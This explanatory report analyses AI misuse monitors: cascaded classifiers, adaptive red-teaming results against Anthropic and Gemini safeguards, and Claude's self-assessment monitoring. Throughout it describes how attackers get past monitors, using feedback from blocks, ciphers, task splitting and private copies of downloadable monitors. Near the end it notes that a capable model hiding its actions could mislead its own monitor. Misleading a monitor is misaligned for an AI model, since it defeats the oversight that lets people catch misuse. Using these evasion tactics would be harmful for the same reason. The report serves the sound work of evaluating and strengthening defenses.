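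Each layer can also miss a real incident. If each of the four layers passes on 95% of the real incidents it receives, only 81% reach a human. The early layers should therefore escalate generously, as in Anthropic's cascade. The later layers can make mistakes too. Hall and Thompson write that METR's investigators finished their work unsure whether their AI tools had described the agents' behavior truthfully.

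OpenAI tests its layers on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and also audits current internal traffic. The audits matter because recorded incidents include only the ones that somebody noticed.

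## How monitors hold up under adaptive attack

A static test runs a monitor on a fixed collection of recorded attacks, so it covers only attacks that somebody has already found. In an adaptive attack, people or programs target the specific monitor in use, see what it blocks and try something else.

Testing a monitor on known attacks can give a very different impression from having people try to break it. In 2025 Anthropic ran a new set of classifiers on 10,000 prompts that applied known jailbreaks to 25 harmful biology questions. According to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), the classifiers blocked 99.7% of the prompts, along with 98.3% of the successful attacks from an earlier bug bounty, a program that pays outsiders to report weaknesses. Red-teaming, in which testers play the part of attackers, still turned up several jailbreaks that extracted information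 about weapons, though most of them gave much poorer answers than an unguarded model would.

In 2026, Claude Fable 5's safeguards blocked every offensive hacking task in tests that made no attempt to evade them, SC Media reports. When an automated attacker had 400 turns to complete a task and could go back after a block, 5.4% of attacks succeeded. The same attacker succeeded 56.6% of the time against Claude Opus 4.8, so Fable's safeguards were much stronger, but the tests without evasion had missed some weaknesses.

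### Why a fixed test overstates robustness

An attacker can keep trying and needs only one success. If each attempt has a 0.3% chance of passing the monitor, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − 0.997ⁿ

If attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds reaches 50% after about 230 attempts. In a public challenge that Anthropic held in February 2025, experienced participants averaged about 80 chats an hour, so 230 attempts would take one person about three hours. Real attempts aren't independent, because variations on a failed idea tend to fail too and attackers learn from what the monitor blocks. The true number of attempts could therefore be higher or lower.

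Developers also train monitors on the attacks they know about. Anthropic wrote some of its training data in the style of known jailbreaks, so a test built from known jailbreaks resembles that data. Cunningham and colleagues warn that relying only on synthetic tests can lead developers to fit their monitors to a narrow set of cases.

Scores on a fixed set of attacks may not rank systems correctly. An older Anthropic system scored 93.1% on the bug-bounty attacks, five points below the new classifiers, although red-teamers had spent thousands of hours attacking it without finding a universal jailbreak. A universal jailbreak is a single strategy that works on most or all of the harmful questions in a subject. Anthropic considers universal jailbreaks the most dangerous kind because someone building a weapon would need answers to dozens of questions.

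The February 2025 challenge shows how much persistence can matter. It tested classifiers from the generation that had cut the success rate of fixed attacks to 4.4%. Participants had to get answers to all eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody succeeded in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, out of 339 who got at least one answer. Anthropic judged one of their methods universal and another borderline. The four spent an estimated average of 50 hours each.

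Some features of the challenge made the attackers' work easier. An automated grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real weapon builder would have to test the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, though in ordinary use it could have investigated accounts that kept triggering them.

### Four Anthropic systems under attack

Cunningham and colleagues had people red-team four successive systems. They gave participants eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and paid them for jailbreaks that worked on many of them. A language model counted the expected details in each answer, and an answer passed if it earned at least half an unguarded model's score. The researchers classed an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it produced passing answers to more than five of the eight questions.

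The researchers divided the number of vulnerabilities by the number of queries, because some systems faced far more attempts than others. They left out users whom the classifiers rarely blocked, since those users were probably not attacking the system. The intervals in the table are calculated from the published counts.

| System | Watched model | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Rate per thousand queries | 95% interval |
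|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 0.010–0.032 |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 0.001–0.032 |
| Small classifier, then larger classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 0.003–0.021 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.00013–0.028 |

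The rate for the final system is about a quarter of the first system's, but it rests on a single vulnerability. If vulnerabilities turn up at random at a rate of λ per thousand queries, the chance of finding k of them in 198,000 queries follows the Poisson distribution:

P(k) = e^(−198λ) (198λ)ᵏ / k!

The interval runs from 0.00013, where the chance of finding at least one vulnerability is about 2.5%, to 0.028, where the chance of finding one or none is also about 2.5%. It includes the first system's rate of 0.019. If the final system had that same rate, testers would still find at most one vulnerability in this many queries about 12% of the time.

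The evidence is stronger when the three later systems are combined. Together they had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, less than half the first system's rate. If all four systems had the same true rate, the first would have had 13 or more of the 21 vulnerabilities only about 4.5% of the time. This is fairly good evidence that the later systems are harder to beat, but the counts are too small to rank those three against each other. For example, if the final system had the same rate as the third, it would have had at most one vulnerability about half the time.

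Cunningham and colleagues also changed the red-teaming program for the third and fourth systems. They replaced four of the eight questions, gave participants sample questions with grading lists, and stopped deducting queries from a limited credit. They raised the top reward to $35,000 and paid less for attacks that worked on fewer questions. The samples probably helped attackers, while free queries may have encouraged casual attempts that lowered the rate. The monitored model changed too, but they think this matters little because the classifiers account for most of a system's robustness.

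Discovery times didn't improve steadily either. Four attacks on the first system got answers to all eight questions, and by the participants' own estimates they took an average of 27 hours. Only one attack on the exchange classifier did so, and it took 100 hours. High-risk vulnerabilities in the third system took an average of 33 hours to find, and the only one in the final system took 30.

No participant in the bounty program found a jailbreak that made the third system answer every question in as much detail as an unguarded model. However, expert testers outside the program found universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and substantial effort. A bounty program therefore tests a system only against the people who take part, and a better-equipped attacker may do much better. The same caution applies to the final system, for which Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*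 reported no universal jailbreak after more than 1,700 hours of testing.

An attack that gets past the monitor may also make the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues tested two attacks on Claude Opus 4 with GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The model's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% under one attack and to 32.3% under the other. This difference suggests that attackers could find methods that reduce accuracy less, so an operator can't rely on the lost accuracy for protection.

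### Judging the response together with the prompt

The main change after the first system was the exchange classifier, which reads the prompt and response together. To get past it, an attacker has to make the pair look harmless, which is harder than making each text look harmless alone.

Cunningham and colleagues made the exchange classifier by giving their standard input classifier the responses as well as the inputs, without special training. Better training data therefore can't explain the improvement.

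The exchange classifier's advantage could be partly due to its size, however. It is a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 3.5, while the first system used a smaller model to check responses. The larger model is also why the exchange classifier cost 50% more to run. A fairer test would have compared it with separate classifiers whose response checker was as large as Haiku. The private codes described earlier are still a good reason for a monitor to read the prompt and response together. They are also a reason to include earlier turns of the conversation, which PwC's encoders did not receive.

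### Combining monitors that make different mistakes

Adding a second monitor helps most when it catches the attacks that the first one misses. Suppose two monitors miss shares m₁ and m₂ of attacks, and the correlation between their misses is ρ. The share that both miss is

m₁m₂ + ρ √(m₁(1 − m₁) m₂(1 − m₂))

If two monitors each miss 10% of attacks and their misses are independent, 1% of attacks get past both. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, 5.5% get past both. If they always miss the same attacks, 10% get past both, and the second monitor catches no additional attacks.

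Flagging every exchange that either monitor flags would also combine the false alarms of both. Anthropic's final system avoids this by averaging the scores of its probe and its text classifier and applying one threshold to the average.

The earlier finding that the probe and the Haiku 4.5 classifier tend to make different mistakes is based on how they ranked the recorded attacks. Cunningham and colleagues compared the rankings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings match and 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation was lower for this pair than for the Haiku classifier paired with a smaller text classifier.

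All three monitors were trained on the same kind of data, so the difference probably comes from what each takes as input or from the underlying models. The probe ranked attacks differently from the other classifiers even though it was trained on probabilities that a text classifier had assigned to the training exchanges.

It is less clear that reading activations makes the difference. The probe used activations from Claude Sonnet 4, and both text classifiers were built on smaller models. A text classifier built on Sonnet 4 might also disagree with the Haiku one. Separating the effect of the method from that of the model would require testing such a classifier.

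Rank correlation is also an indirect measure, because two monitors can rank most attacks differently and still both give low scores to the few that matter. The combination stopped more of the recorded attacks than either monitor alone, which is better evidence, but those attacks were also a fixed set. An attacker working against the combination will look for attacks that both monitors miss, and testing on recorded attacks doesn't measure how hard those are to find.

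Because the system is a cascade, it can't stop an attack that the probe fails to escalate. Anthropic argues that probes are hard to fool because an attacker can manipulate a model's output more easily than its internal representations. Red-teaming of the final system supports this only weakly, since it tested the whole system and not the probe alone.

### Gemini's monitors under automated red-teaming

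Probes did less well in Google DeepMind's tests. Kramár and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite hacking requests to get them past a monitor, which produced 431 test prompts. Because a rewritten request could turn out to be harmless, the team counted an attack as successful only if the monitor failed to flag it and a grading model judged the response at least as harmful as one from a version of Gemini without safety training.

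The table shows the share of these prompts that each monitor missed, alongside its results on plain hacking requests and on jailbreaks that were already public.

| Monitor | Plain requests missed | Public jailbreaks missed | Red-team prompts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 8.7% | 20.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.0% | 10.6% | 33.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 11.4% | 10.6% | 41.8% |
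| Selected probe | 8.6% | 2.4% | 42.5% |

The selected probe missed less than a third as many public jailbreaks as Flash, but twice as many red-team prompts. A company that tested only with public jailbreaks would have chosen the probe, even though it did worse against new ones. With 431 prompts, the sampling error on each red-team figure is at most about five percentage points, far too small to explain the gap between the probe and Flash.

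A version of the same probe that used a different rule to combine token scores missed only 23.0% of the red-team prompts, close to Flash's rate, so the selected probe's result doesn't show that probes in general are easier to fool. That version also flagged somewhat more harmless prompts, including 12.1% of those about security, compared with 9.1% for the selected probe. The miss rate also depends on the threshold. When the team set it to reduce false alarms, the selected probe missed 69.6% of the red-team prompts.

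These attacks were also not fully adaptive, because every monitor faced the same prompts. The team first gave an attacking model several turns and told it after each one whether it had passed the monitor and obtained a harmful answer. Ten turns with this feedback worked no better than ten fresh first attempts, so the team kept only a single attempt. The attacking model evidently made little use of the feedback. The February 2025 challenge suggests that people can do better, since one of its questions took participants at least 40 rounds of feedback from the grader. A skilled and persistent person could therefore probably get past the monitors more often than the Gemini miss rates indicate.

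Google's AlphaEvolve system also automatically found better instructions for the attacking model, which raised its success rate per attempt from 20% to 26%. Strong attacks may therefore take less effort as such tools improve. Kramár and colleagues say their methods do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks. Studies that tried to defeat monitors and similar defenses have found that adaptive attackers can get past most of them.

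### The missing comparison for encoders

Neither Anthropic's four systems nor Google's tests included an encoder classifier. PwC's comparison covered several kinds of attack, but it scored the encoders on recorded responses, so the attackers could not adjust to the encoders' verdicts. These studies therefore give no figure for encoders comparable with Anthropic's vulnerability rates or Google's red-team miss rates.

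Some of the lessons should still apply. An encoder can take the prompt and the response together as input, as LeanGuard does, and an operator can average its score with a probe's. It is an open question whether an encoder and a probe make more independent errors than two language models do.

Monitors that anyone can download, whether encoders or guard models, have a further weakness because an attacker can test prompts on a private copy as often as necessary without risking an account. Anthropic's testers, by contrast, had to send every attempt to the company's servers. A business that uses a downloaded monitor unchanged should therefore not expect the vulnerability rates in Anthropic's table.

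### Repairing a monitor after an attack

Developers can also adapt. When someone reports a jailbreak, Anthropic has language models write many variations of it and retrains the classifier on them. In a test, Anthropic split about 16,000 red-teaming prompts by date and trained the classifier on variations of the earlier half, which cut the success rate of the later half from 11% to 0.53%. Building the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took one or two hours, although deploying it could take days.

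However, the false-alarm rate on advanced biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. The test was also static, because the people who wrote the later prompts were attacking the old classifier. It shows that a developer can quickly fix known weaknesses, but not how long attackers would need to find new ones.

Anthropic's own target allows for some successful attacks. In 2025 it expected highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks to be available on at most one day in every five to ten. This was a forecast, not a measurement, but the share of time a working jailbreak is available is a useful way to think about robustness. It depends on how often attackers find weaknesses and how fast a company detects and repairs them.

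Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. Governments, private organizations and Anthropic's own teams had tested its safeguards for thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. Within days of the release, the US government learned that Amazon researchers had found a way to make the model identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code that exploited one. The government imposed export controls on June 12, and Anthropic suspended the model for all users until July 1.

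Anthropic considered the bypass minor because several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities. It attributed the limited harm partly to the safety margin described earlier. When a monitor blocks many requests that are probably harmless, an attack that gets slightly past it may get only those requests through. Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding. The 99% figure covers only that technique, so it is weak evidence of how well the classifier would block others.

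Anthropic expects that someone will eventually find universal jailbreaks, and it aims to make them take a lot of effort to produce and to shut them down quickly. For the later Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports no evidence of a jailbreak of critical severity. It kept a wide safety margin for Fable 5.1 because the model is better at hacking, but reduced false alarms compared with Fable 5 at launch.

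## Whether a monitor must be as capable as the system it watches

Anthropic describes the classifiers that guard Claude Fable 5 as "smaller, automated AI systems". If small systems can do this job well, a company can check everything its best model writes for a fraction of what the model itself costs to run. The argument that they can't do it well runs as follows:

1. To judge whether an output is harmful, a monitor has to understand it.
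2. A less capable model understands less.
3. A weak monitor will therefore miss some of the harm that a strong model can express.

Even if both premises are true, a monitor might not need to be as capable as the model it watches. A slightly weaker monitor might miss very little, and the argument can't be used to estimate how much it would miss.

### Recognizing harmful content and producing it

Judging a text takes some understanding, but often less than writing it does. A chemistry student who couldn't work out how to make a nerve agent could probably recognize instructions for making one from the product's name and ingredients. If a policy bans a whole subject, the monitor only needs to recognize that subject.

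Most policies allow a lot of harmless work on dangerous subjects. A monitor that recognizes only the subject will block this work, as Fable 5's classifier apparently did with the question "What is protein?" Understanding AI reported that the same question got a normal answer soon afterwards.

Anthropic considers cybersecurity a particularly challenging area for safeguards. A monitor may need expertise to tell a harmless test for a software flaw from a working attack, so the first premise is strongest in this area.

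A strong model can also write in ways that a weak monitor can't read, for example in a cipher the user has just taught it. The monitor can treat unreadable text as suspicious, as Anthropic's chemical-weapons policy requires. However, this raises false alarms on unusual but innocent text, and it misses harm that looks ordinary, such as when an attacker splits a forbidden task into harmless-looking pieces of code.

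### How much a smaller classifier loses

Applying one policy is a narrower skill than general understanding, so a less capable model may do it well even though it probably understands less overall. Gemini 2.5 Flash outscored the larger Pro at detecting hacking requests, and OpenAI's safety training improved its policy-reading models more than making them six times as large did. Measuring the effect of size alone requires training models of several sizes on the same data.

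In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025), Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic trained classifiers of five sizes from the Claude 3 Sonnet family to detect requests for help with biological weapons. The largest was the same size as the watched model, and the others needed about 25%, 9%, 2% and 0.6% of the computation of the largest. They trained all five on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half harmful and half harmless.

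The researchers also tested detectors that reuse the watched model's own computation. Some were linear probes. Another used the watched model's layers unchanged except for the last, which the researchers retrained to answer a question about the prompt with "harmful" or "not". The table shows which separate classifier each detector came closest to.

| Detector | Extra computation, as a share of the watched model's | Size of separate classifier with similar accuracy |
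|---|---|---|
| Probe, average over all tokens | about 0.1% | worse than the smallest (0.6%) |
| Probe, highest moving average | about 0.1% | between 2% and 9% |
| Probe on a question added after the prompt | about 3% | between 2% and 9% |
| Retrained final layer | about 4% | about 25% |

Anthropic keeps the design of the watched model secret, so the compute figures for the moving-average probe, the averaging probe and the retrained layer are illustrative. The researchers measured accuracy with a version of AUROC that covers false positive rates from 0.1% to 10% on a logarithmic scale, so the range from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as the range from 1% to 10%.

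On this subject, the retrained layer was nearly as accurate as the full-size classifier, and so was the separate classifier a quarter of that size. This is good evidence that a monitor doesn't have to be as capable as the model it watches, although the much smaller classifiers did worse.

A probe on the watched model's activations performed about as well as a separate model 2% of the watched model's size. With one retrained layer to interpret the activations, the monitor performed about as well as a separate model 25% of that size. Retraining the last 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers brought no clear further gain. The probe's performance doesn't mean that a tiny model can understand everything a large one can, because the watched model has already processed the text and the probe only interprets the resulting activations.

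Another finding gives the capability argument some support. The partly retrained models had errors as large as those of much smaller classifiers on prompts like those in the training data, but did far better on the test set, which included unfamiliar kinds of attacks. The researchers think the larger underlying model helped them generalize. If so, capability matters most for attacks missing from the training data, and a developer who tests a small monitor only on familiar attacks will underestimate its weaknesses.

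The study has several limits. Its detectors read only prompts, so it doesn't test whether a small model can understand a large model's answers. The human attackers whose prompts it used were targeting other Claude models and knew nothing about these detectors. The researchers gave each small classifier training data in proportion to its size, and they note that longer training or training to imitate a larger model might narrow the gap.

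Anthropic's later systems partly address the first gap because they also check responses. In the latest system, a small Claude Haiku model and a probe guarded the larger Claude Sonnet 4.5, and human attackers found only one serious vulnerability. The probe used the larger model's activations, so better information made up for some of the monitors' lack of capability. Reading the prompt together with the response helps a weak monitor in the same way.

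### The "bitter lesson" of early 2025

In AI research, the "bitter lesson" is that general methods that use more computation tend to beat specialized ones. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, a 2025 study from the French AI safety center CeSIA, applied this idea to monitors. The study introduced a benchmark called BELLS and used it to compare commercial safety products with general language models. The tests were run in January and February 2025, so the products and models tested are now old.

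BELLS has 990 plainly worded prompts, divided equally into harmless, borderline and harmful, across 11 categories of harm. The researchers turned these into more than 5,000 disguised versions using three kinds of attack. Some encoded the text, some wrapped it in a story, and some came from PAIR, a method in which a language model writes the attack. The overall score was, in effect,

score = 0.25 × D + 0.25 × A + 0.5 × (1 − F)

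where D is recall on plain harmful prompts, A is recall on disguised ones, and F is the false positive rate on plain harmless prompts. A monitor that flagged nothing would score 0.5, as would one that flagged everything.

The general models, including GPT-4, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5, beat all the specialized products when given a one-line instruction to classify the prompt as harmful or benign. Two of the products, LLM Guard and Prompt Guard, caught none of the plain requests in some of the most dangerous categories, such as hacking and weapons of mass destruction. LLM Guard did well against PAIR but caught no requests encoded in base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and numbers. Some products also flagged a request for a hot chocolate recipe when it came inside a known jailbreak template.

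These products had evidently learned to recognize jailbreaks but not harm. That is a serious failure in a general-purpose monitor, but it may be due more to training than to capability. Prompt Guard and LLM Guard specialize in detecting jailbreaks and similar attacks, so a plain question about bombs was partly outside what they were built to detect. The researchers reply that a filter in real use has to handle both attacks and plain harmful questions.

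The comparison with Llama Guard 4 is fairer, because Meta built that model to judge content. The researchers tested it only on plain prompts, where it did worse than every general model they used. The best specialized product was NVIDIA's NeMo, which used GPT-3.5 Turbo, a general model, as its judge. Both results favor general models, but the researchers didn't know how many parameters most of the products had, so they couldn't plot accuracy against size. They add that a general model's verdicts may reflect its developer's safety policies more than its ability to detect harm.

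Generally capable models also didn't always give a usable verdict. The general Llama models failed to answer the classification question more than half the time, so the researchers had to leave them out.

Small monitors did better in later comparisons. PwC's encoders had higher F1 scores than two of the five prompted judges, and Anthropic's trained classifiers stopped more jailbreaks than prompted judges based on a larger Claude model. BELLS recommends systems like Anthropic's, which start from a general language model and then train it for the task. This advice calls for building monitors from strong general models, but doesn't require them to be as strong as the model they watch.

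### Claude as a monitor of its own conversations

Anthropic's *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, October 2026) describes a monitor that is as capable as the model it watches, because it is the same model. After each of Claude's responses, the system adds a short instruction asking Claude to reflect on the safety of the conversation. Claude then states whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm, how urgently a person should review it, and whether Claude refused, and adds a one-sentence explanation.

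*每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, adds that users don't see this step and that the assessment doesn't become part of the later conversation. It puts the structured output at about ten tokens and the added computation at less than 2%. The added computation is small because prompt caching spares the server from processing the conversation again. Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers, by comparison, added about 23%. Self-assessment therefore largely removes the usual objection to a highly capable monitor, which is that it needs too much computation.

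The researchers who tested the retrained layers in 2025 considered training the watched model itself to classify harm but decided against it, partly because this might have side effects on its other work. The self-assessment team found a way to limit such side effects. According to 凤凰网, a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, read the full safety rules and wrote example assessments. Claude then learned to imitate these examples, and the training penalized only errors in the assessment, ignoring the user's messages and Claude's answers.

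A second stage used reinforcement learning to reward Claude for a valid format, a correct flag, the right category and subcategory, a correct statement about whether it had refused, and a priority score close to the teacher's.

On Fable 5, at a 1% false positive rate, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger prompted classifier flagged as potentially harmful. It flagged 94% of the high-priority ones, so the conversations it missed were mostly less serious.

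These percentages measure agreement with another monitor, which can differ a lot from recall. Suppose the stronger classifier flags 1,000 conversations, of which 800 are really harmful, and misses another 200 harmful ones. If self-assessment flags 780 of those 1,000 conversations, it could have caught as few as 580 of the 1,000 harmful conversations or as many as 980:

- In the worst case, its 780 flags include all 200 of the reference's mistakes, and it also misses the 200 that the reference missed.
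- In the best case, all 780 are harmful, and it catches the other 200 as well.

In the best case, those 200 extra catches would count as false positives, because the reference had passed them. This is plausible, since Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods didn't identify. The actual false positive rate could therefore be below 1%.

### The trend across four models

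Zhang and colleagues say that the assessments improve as the models do. 凤凰网 reports that in a test of four models of different sizes, recall at a 1% false positive rate was about 16% for the smallest model and 96% for the largest. The 96% and Fable 5's 78% evidently come from different tests, so comparing them can't show which model is the better judge.

The increase from 16% to 96% is the most striking evidence for the capability argument, but it is partly circular. If the correct answers come from a stronger model, as they did for Fable 5, a larger model may score better partly because it resembles the model that supplied them. Labels from human experts would avoid this problem.

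The low score at the bottom also doesn't show the best that a small monitor can do. LeanGuard, with only 395 million parameters, had 44.8% recall on public benchmarks at the same false positive rate. The tests are too different for a direct comparison, but a small model trained only to classify might well beat a small general model that assesses its own conversations.

Size mattered much less in Anthropic's 2025 study, where a classifier a quarter as large as the watched model did nearly as well as a full-size one. The range of sizes may explain some of the difference, since the smallest of the four self-assessing models may be far less than a quarter of the largest one's size. The breadth of the task probably matters too. The 2025 classifiers had to detect only content about biological weapons, while self-assessment covers potential violations of Anthropic's whole usage policy. A small model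 can learn the signs of one kind of harm from 70,000 examples but has less capacity to learn the signs of every kind.

A further experiment supports this explanation. Anthropic removed all examples of cyberattacks or financial fraud from the training data and then tested self-assessment on those subjects. 凤凰网 reports that recall barely fell, and that it stayed at 80% or higher for fraud. Claude had already learned what fraud was in its general training, so it didn't need the examples. The small label-reading encoders described earlier did much worse with unfamiliar labels. For an operator who can't predict the next kind of abuse, the ability to detect unfamiliar harms is a stronger reason to use a capable monitor than a few extra points of recall on known ones.

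Some decisions still depend on facts that no model can work out from the conversation. Anthropic's system lets an administrator add a note to the self-assessment instruction, for example that a user has permission to look for flaws in a particular open-source program. Claude then allows work on that program and continues to flag attacks on anything else. The note adds only a few tokens, and without it even a more capable monitor would have to guess whether the user had permission.

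Self-assessment improves automatically when the watched model improves, while a separate monitor stays the same until someone replaces it. This matters because better coding and reasoning also make a model more useful to criminals, as Zhang and colleagues point out. But a developer can build a new monitor from each generation of small models, as Anthropic did when it moved from Claude Haiku 3.5 to Haiku 4.5, so the monitor can improve along with the watched model even if it is always less capable.

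### Independence from the watched model

A monitor can be capable and still make the same mistakes as the model it watches. O'Shei (2026) argues in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context* that small moderation models lack depth but are isolated from the prompt that persuaded the main model to cooperate. If an attacker has convinced Claude that it is a character in a novel who explains how to make explosives, Claude may still accept that story when it assesses the conversation.

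A separate monitor that reads the prompt isn't completely isolated, because the prompt can mislead it too. But it has different weights from the system it watches, and it hasn't just spent twenty turns playing a character.

Long conversations may make the problem worse. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) compared conversations of 11 and 101 turns and found that models became less safe under persistent pressure, with safety falling as low as 15% at 101 turns. This is possibly because a model's earlier concessions stay in the conversation and encourage further ones. Those concessions are also in the conversation when the model assesses itself. The study didn't test self-assessment, so it gives only an indirect reason for concern.

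There is also evidence that a model can recognize harm it has failed to refuse. In the BELLS evaluation, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answers were inconsistent with its own verdicts on about 30% of prompts, and those of Mistral Large and Grok-2 on more than half. These figures include harmless prompts that a model refused, but models often answered requests that they also classified as harmful. Asking for a verdict separately can therefore catch some of a model's failures to refuse. The verdicts came from a simple classification prompt, which is an easier setting than the end of a long manipulative conversation.

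Self-assessment did poorly in a more direct test. When Anthropic used it to block attacks in real time, the attackers' success rate fell only from 79% to 54%, 凤凰网 reports. The successful attackers found wording that got a harmful answer from Claude without triggering a flag from the same model. According to the article, the defense was weak because each block showed attackers which message to rewrite. A separate classifier would give them the same feedback, so only testing both monitors against the same attackers could show how much of the weakness comes from using one model for both jobs.

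Anthropic instead runs self-assessment in the background, so attackers don't learn they have been flagged. Each night the system groups the flags by customer, and accounts with several high-priority flags in a day go to the safety team. One investigation found more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse from a single API customer, which Anthropic reported to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. In September 2026 self-assessment also led Anthropic to a group that was using Claude Code to automate romance and investment scams. A monitor used this way doesn't have to catch every message, because it has many chances to flag a customer who breaks the rules thousands of times.

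Anthropic uses separate AI systems to block requests to Fable 5, according to its launch announcement, quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. O'Shei expects companies to combine self-checks with outside controls that the model can't bypass through persuasion.

Some shared blind spots do little harm. The probe that couldn't detect requests in ciphers was reading a model that couldn't decode those ciphers either, so the model couldn't give useful answers to them. A shared blind spot is more dangerous when the model can help without recognizing the purpose. For example, it might write five harmless-looking functions of a malicious program in five separate conversations, and if asked to assess each conversation, it would probably judge all five harmless.

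Misconduct by the model is a separate problem from misuse by users, because a capable model that was hiding its actions might also mislead its monitor, especially if the model itself wrote the monitor's verdict.

For misuse, adding a weaker monitor with independent errors can help more than adding a stronger one that repeats the first monitor's mistakes. In the earlier example, two monitors each miss 10% of attacks, their misses have a correlation of 0.5, and 5.5% of attacks get past both. If the second monitor missed 30% of attacks but its errors were independent of the first's, only 3% would get past both.

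Cunningham and colleagues (2025) found a similar benefit in practice. When a detector that used little compute screened prompts before the full-size classifier, the pair was sometimes slightly more accurate than the classifier alone. They attribute this to uncorrelated errors, since the first detector removed many of the classifier's false alarms and few of its correct flags. They warn that the benefit might disappear if attackers found the first detector easier to fool.

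A monitor can share the blind spots of the system it watches even when it is a separate model. Claude learned self-assessment from Mythos Preview, so if Mythos Preview missed some kind of harm, Claude probably learned to miss it too. Anthropic's separate classifiers have a similar weakness because Claude models generated their training data. A developer who wants monitors with different blind spots therefore has to vary the source of the labels as well as the monitoring model.
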